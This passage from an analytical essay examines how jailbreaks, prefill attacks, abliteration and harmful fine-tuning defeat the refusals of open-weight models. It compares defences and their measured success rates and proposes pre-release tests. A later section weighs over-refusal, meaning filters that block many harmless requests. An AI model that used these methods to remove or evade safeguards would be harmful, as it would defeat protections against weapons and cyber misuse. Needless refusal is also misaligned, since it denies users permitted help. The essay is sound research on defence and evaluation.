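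Some hosts also refuse prefilled answers, which blocks the attack that worked on up to 99.4% of requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The only drawback is that users can no longer prefill answers for ordinary purposes. Refusing prefills would not have stopped the public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which needed only the user's message.

A host's rules cover only its own customers. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on its developer's service with a filter running, and on another company's service with the official weights and no filter. Reasoning was on only in the first setup, so any difference in results cannot be attributed to the filter alone. But the audit shows that a customer can get the same model without the filter by changing hosts.

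### Training a model to recover

A defense meant for downloaded copies has to be in the weights. Refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so one remedy is to train the model on answers that begin badly. Qi and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They gave the model a harmful request *x* and the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer, *h<sub>1:k</sub>*, and trained it to refuse from there by lowering

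$$-\log P_M(\text{refusal} \mid x, h_{1:k})$$

In half of the examples *k* was zero, which is ordinary refusal training. In the rest it was a random number up to 100.

A simple change to the training data cut the rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% under a five-token prefill and from 57.0% to 4.5% under a 40-token prefill. This shows that prefill attacks exploit a gap in training that developers can narrow.

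However, the test resembled the training. Both used openings taken from harmful answers, and the test openings were shorter than the longest ones in training. In the February prefill study, the most successful openings imitated a system notice approving the request, and Qi and colleagues did not train the model on those. The model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples, which anyone with the weights can do.

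### Circuit breakers and adversarial training

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 as a defence that does not rely on the model writing a refusal. They record the model's internal activity while it produces harmful text, then train the model to move away from that activity. When the model starts to write something harmful, its output breaks down. In principle this works at any point in an answer, so a prefill helps an attacker much less.

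The original tests of circuit breakers were encouraging, but Nasr and colleagues later included them among the 12 defenses they attacked with adaptive methods, and most of those defenses failed more than 90% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues write that no major developer is publicly known to use circuit breakers or adversarial training of this kind. They suggest this may be because the methods cause needless refusals and are complicated to implement.

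In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. The attacks can be jailbreak prompts or direct changes to the model's activations. Some versions remove the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several such methods, which typically make the attack used in training much less successful.

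That protection is less certain against other attacks. In one 7-billion-parameter model that Young describes, adversarial training moved the internal signal for refusal to an earlier layer but did not spread it out, so an attacker who searched every layer could still find it. Other defenses plant false refusal directions to mislead abliteration tools, but they may be of little use against newer tools that do not look for a direction.

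A stranger proposal in the same review is to train the model so that, when an attacker removes its refusals, it gives false answers to dangerous requests. The attacker would then have to work out which answers to trust, but so would a researcher who had edited the model for a legitimate reason.

### Reasoning about safety before answering

A reasoning model can assess a request, or its own planned answer, before it replies. This can help considerably on a hosted service. For example, Kimi K3 completely resisted a universal jailbreak when its reasoning was on.

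However, the person running a downloaded copy controls the model's reasoning, so they can bypass a safeguard that depends on it. When the February testers left gpt-oss-120b's reasoning empty, the model lost much of its protection.

### Defenses built to survive tampering

Kuo and colleagues tested two of the defences designed specifically for open weights, TAR and SEAM, against attacks that need no further training of the model.

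TAR simulates an attacker during training. It repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. SEAM tries to make the attack backfire. It lowers

$$\cos\left(\nabla L_{\text{harmful}},\; \nabla L_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

where each ∇*L* is the change in the weights that training on that kind of text would call for. When the cosine is negative, the two changes point in opposing directions, and training the model to be harmful makes it worse at everything else.

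Both defenses assume that an attacker will train the model. But a pretrained model has usually learned the harmful material already, so an attacker may only need to remove the refusals. Kuo and colleagues did that with abliteration, and separately with one generic prefill. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, along with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

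| Added defense | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 47.4% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. TAR did better but lowered the model's score by about 20 points on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. Few developers would release a model with that much damage.

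The ICML conference lists the work as *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*. According to the abstract in that listing, the attacks raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The full paper's abstract gives the top of the range as 96%, which matches the table's figure for SEAM. The 97% figure is for the model with no added defence. "Under 10%" is also not quite accurate, because the TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack.

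Abliteration accounted for most of the attack's success. Against TAR and SEAM on this model, the prefill alone never got above 13% on AdvBench or 10% on BeaverTails. The prefill was a single generic opening, which is a weak kind, so these results do not show that the two defences resist stronger ones.

The abliteration figures are also a best case for the attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as broken if any version worked. When they used only the version that had done best on a separate set of requests, the success rate on AdvBench was 84% against SEAM and 30% against TAR. The results for TAR also vary between experiments, with the full search succeeding on 33% of HarmBench requests in one and 77% in another. TAR seems to offer some resistance, but it is hard to say how much.

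Kuo and colleagues also propose a partial fix called abliteration-resistant tuning. During training, it repeatedly abliterates the model and adjusts the weights to make the edited version worse at producing harmful text. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did nothing against harmful fine-tuning. Adding it to TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning attacks to 43%, from 76.6% with no defence, but abliteration still succeeded 67% of the time, so the combination offers little protection against it.

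Ordinary new releases have not become reliably harder to abliterate either. Young compared an older and a newer model in five pairs from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, using 972 harmful requests. After standard abliteration, the newer model's refusal rate was between 1 point lower and 37 points higher than the older one's. With a newer editing method, the difference ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only the increase for OLMo under standard abliteration was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Each attack was limited to 100 search trials, so an attacker who ran more could probably remove more refusals.

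### Removing the knowledge

All these defences are meant to stop a model from outputting material it has learned. If the training data never contained that material, a jailbreak can extract much less.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge but showed no loss of unrelated ability. They then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of dangerous biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

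Neither prompting nor abliteration can restore knowledge that is missing from the weights, so the attacker has to supply it, which can be easy. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A model with a search tool might find that information itself.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, so the experiment cannot rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology left in its training data.

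Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and the effect was much weaker at that scale. The model still solved 81% of software-exploit tasks, down from 90.5%, probably because it kept its general coding skill.

Even that modest cut may have served the company's stated aim of not making open-weight models better at hacking than they already were. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower, but would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash without the removal. The test is Moonshot's own, so this is weak evidence about real attacks.

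K3.1 Pro still did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, a level AISI says no earlier open-weight model had reached. The networks had defenses such as live antivirus software and patched machines, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that K3.1 Pro got around them in some runs. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI did not test the version without the cuts, so its results can't show how much difference the cuts made.

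Removing training data looks most promising when the danger comes from specific facts that few harmless tasks require. It has to happen before or during training, so a developer that discovers a problem just before launch cannot do this without expensive retraining.

### Is resisting jailbreaks worth the trouble?

There is good evidence that anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model, which may make it seem pointless to have the model resist clever prompts. Young describes abliteration, a method of removing refusals, as needing a few hundred example prompts and a single graphics chip, and automated tools now do the work. Many people have also published edited models, so an attacker may not have to edit anything.

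Further training can also remove refusals from both open and closed models. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that harmful fine-tuning worked on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three closed models that customers could fine-tune. The companies behind the closed models could restrict or withdraw the fine-tuning service, but DeepSeek could not stop people who already had its model's weights from fine-tuning them.

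Against a skilled group with its own hardware, then, resistance to prompts adds very little. Many attackers are not in that position. The weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model take up about

$$3 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.5 \text{ terabytes}$$

even when each parameter is compressed to half a byte. Holding them takes at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before the model has processed a single word. Most people who want to misuse a model this size will use a hosted copy, where they cannot edit the weights. A smaller model may fit on one chip, and there the objection is much stronger.

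Jailbreaks also spread more easily than edited models. Someone can post a prompt that works wherever a model is hosted, and thousands of people can use it the same afternoon. An edited copy of a very large model needs a host willing to run it, and that host can lose customers, payment services or its chip supplier.

Resistance to jailbreak prompts also matters to honest users. A company with no wish to abliterate an open-weight model still wants the customer-service bot it builds on that model to keep to its rules when a customer pastes in a jailbreak.

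The objection does establish that developers should not count refusals when estimating the worst a released model could do. OpenAI took this approach before releasing its gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It remained behind OpenAI's closed o3 model, which contributed to the company's decision to release. If the fine-tuned version had been far ahead of every available model, a high refusal rate would not have justified releasing gpt-oss-120b.

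### The case for releasing weights

Open weights let a hospital or a law firm run a model without sending its data to another company. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights, along with adapting models to particular tasks, open collaboration, and several kinds of safety research. Much of what researchers know about jailbreaks comes from open-weight models, which they used to discover the refusal direction and to show through measurements that refusal training is shallow.

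FAR.AI's own security tests depended on open-weight models, and the weakness that Timm and colleagues criticize in DeepSeek-V4-Pro made their research on other models easier. They used a jailbroken V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for their leaderboard, and three other open-weight models to rate those requests, because closed models often refused.

Moonshot similarly argues that open-weight models help more organizations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*). But defenders can fix a flaw before an attacker finds it only if they use the model first.

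How much danger a release adds also depends on what attackers could already use. They can jailbreak some closed models cheaply, and another open model may be nearly as good as the new one. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI found, for example, that DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well on one set of hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

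The gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a few months' warning of which capabilities will soon be available without a developer's protections. Those protections still matter, because a closed model's developer can watch for misuse, block accounts, and use those months to improve its filters. After an open release, each host decides which protections to apply.

### A check before release

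Most outside tests come too late to change the weights. FAR.AI published its attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 November, five days after Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and AISI's results followed in December. An old jailbreak is easiest to fix if the developer finds it before releasing the weights.

A developer could organize such a check around what different users will control:

| Test | What the testers change | What it would reveal |
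|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, both unchanged and reworded | User's message | Whether a known weakness survived, and whether a fix covers more than one exact text |
| Attacks that use settings open to a downloader | System message, prefill, reasoning trace | Protection that vanishes outside the developer's app |
| Abliteration and fine-tuning | Weights | What the model can do once its refusals are gone |
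| Harmless requests, some of them inside a jailbreak | User's message | Needless refusals, and refusals triggered only by style |

Old jailbreaks are the easiest to test. Trying 100 of them on all 179 ClearHarm requests would produce 17,900 answers, fewer than the February prefill study collected from each of its 50 models. The set should include the jailbreaks people are sharing for the previous release. Testing those on V4-Pro would have shown that the V3.2 jailbreak still worked.

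Replaying old jailbreak text is only a first step, because an attacker can also rewrite it. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their jailbreaks because they expected exact public prompts to work less well after developers had blocked them. That expectation is sensible for the large closed services they tested, but the V4-Pro test by Struppek and colleagues shows that an exact copy can still work.

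A ready-made benchmark can cover part of the check. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first directly and then inside known kinds of jailbreak. They report the difference as a resilience gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{safe answers without attack} - \text{safe answers under attack}$$

The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Both figures are far below FAR.AI's success rates of 98% and above, but the benchmark averages over 11 kinds of attack, while FAR.AI reported its most effective ones. The benchmark also covers milder subjects such as defamation and copyright.

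The gap differed greatly by model size. It averaged about 21 points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer. If the overall average counts every model equally, the five larger models must have averaged a gap near zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these three may be robust, may have misread the disguised requests, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks would help separate these explanations.

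Maple and colleagues keep the attacks in their benchmark secret so that developers cannot train on the exact test. The same concern is a good reason to have an outside body run part of any check. But the benchmark lets the attacker control only the user's message, so it leaves out prefills, system messages and edited weights, which matter most once people can download the model.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

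FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard in July 2026. Under the standard, no known or easily found version of a listed set of jailbreaks should reliably get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks.

The list contains the 67 building blocks from the leaderboard. Timm and colleagues stress that passing does not make a model secure, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to their target. Failing means attackers can break the model with methods its competitors already defend against.

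*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need more testing. It also says every weakness found has a known defence already in use, and concludes that security today is limited by choice rather than by technology.

That conclusion is much better supported for closed models, the only kind included in the first edition. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and internal signals, adding independent filters, strengthening the ranking of instructions, and testing combined jailbreaks. The monitors and filters work only where someone chooses to run them, so an open-weight developer can meet the standard on its own service and still release a model that fails it when others run the model without them.

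One solution would be to publish two results, one for the developer's service and one for the bare weights. The second should include tests with prefills and an empty reasoning trace. Most current models would probably do badly on it, but other hosts could use it to see how much protection they need to add.

### The price of wrongly refused requests

Stricter safeguards also block people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filters block 15% of harmless ones, as in the STACK experiments. The filters would refuse about

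$$0.15 \times 999{,}900 \approx 150{,}000$$

harmless requests in order to catch at most 100 harmful ones. Ordinary traffic might set off the filters less often than the researchers' test requests did. But because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate can produce far more wrong refusals than right ones.

Defences inside the weights also cause needless refusals. Kuo and colleagues found that ART raised these from zero to 11% on a small Gemma model, but lowered them from 13.5% to 5% when they added it to TAR. Security researchers and biologists are likely to be refused needlessly more often than other users, because their normal questions look dangerous.

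When the weights are public, an honest company that runs the official model puts up with its needless refusals, while an attacker can download an edited copy without them. A defence that is easy to remove and often makes the model refuse harmless requests could therefore do more to inconvenience honest users than to stop attackers.

A safety test should therefore report both kinds of error. FORTRESS, a leaderboard from Scale Labs, gives each model a risk score and a separate score for refusing harmless requests. But it ranks models by risk alone, so a model that refused everything would come first.

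### Rules and commitments

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement. Developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act's open-source exemptions do not cover these models. But the Act does not name jailbreaks that a model must withstand or set a maximum success rate, so a developer could comply without trying the best-known jailbreak for its previous release.

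In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. As described in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, the draft concerns what a technology can do, not how well a model resists misuse, so removing hacking data would be a more natural response than better refusal training.

FAR.AI's standard is voluntary, and so was Moonshot's decision to remove data. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models, even for biology, where developers have worked hardest on them, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research group GovAI. A regulator that wanted to require a jailbreak test before release would first have to choose the attacks,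 the judge and the passing score.
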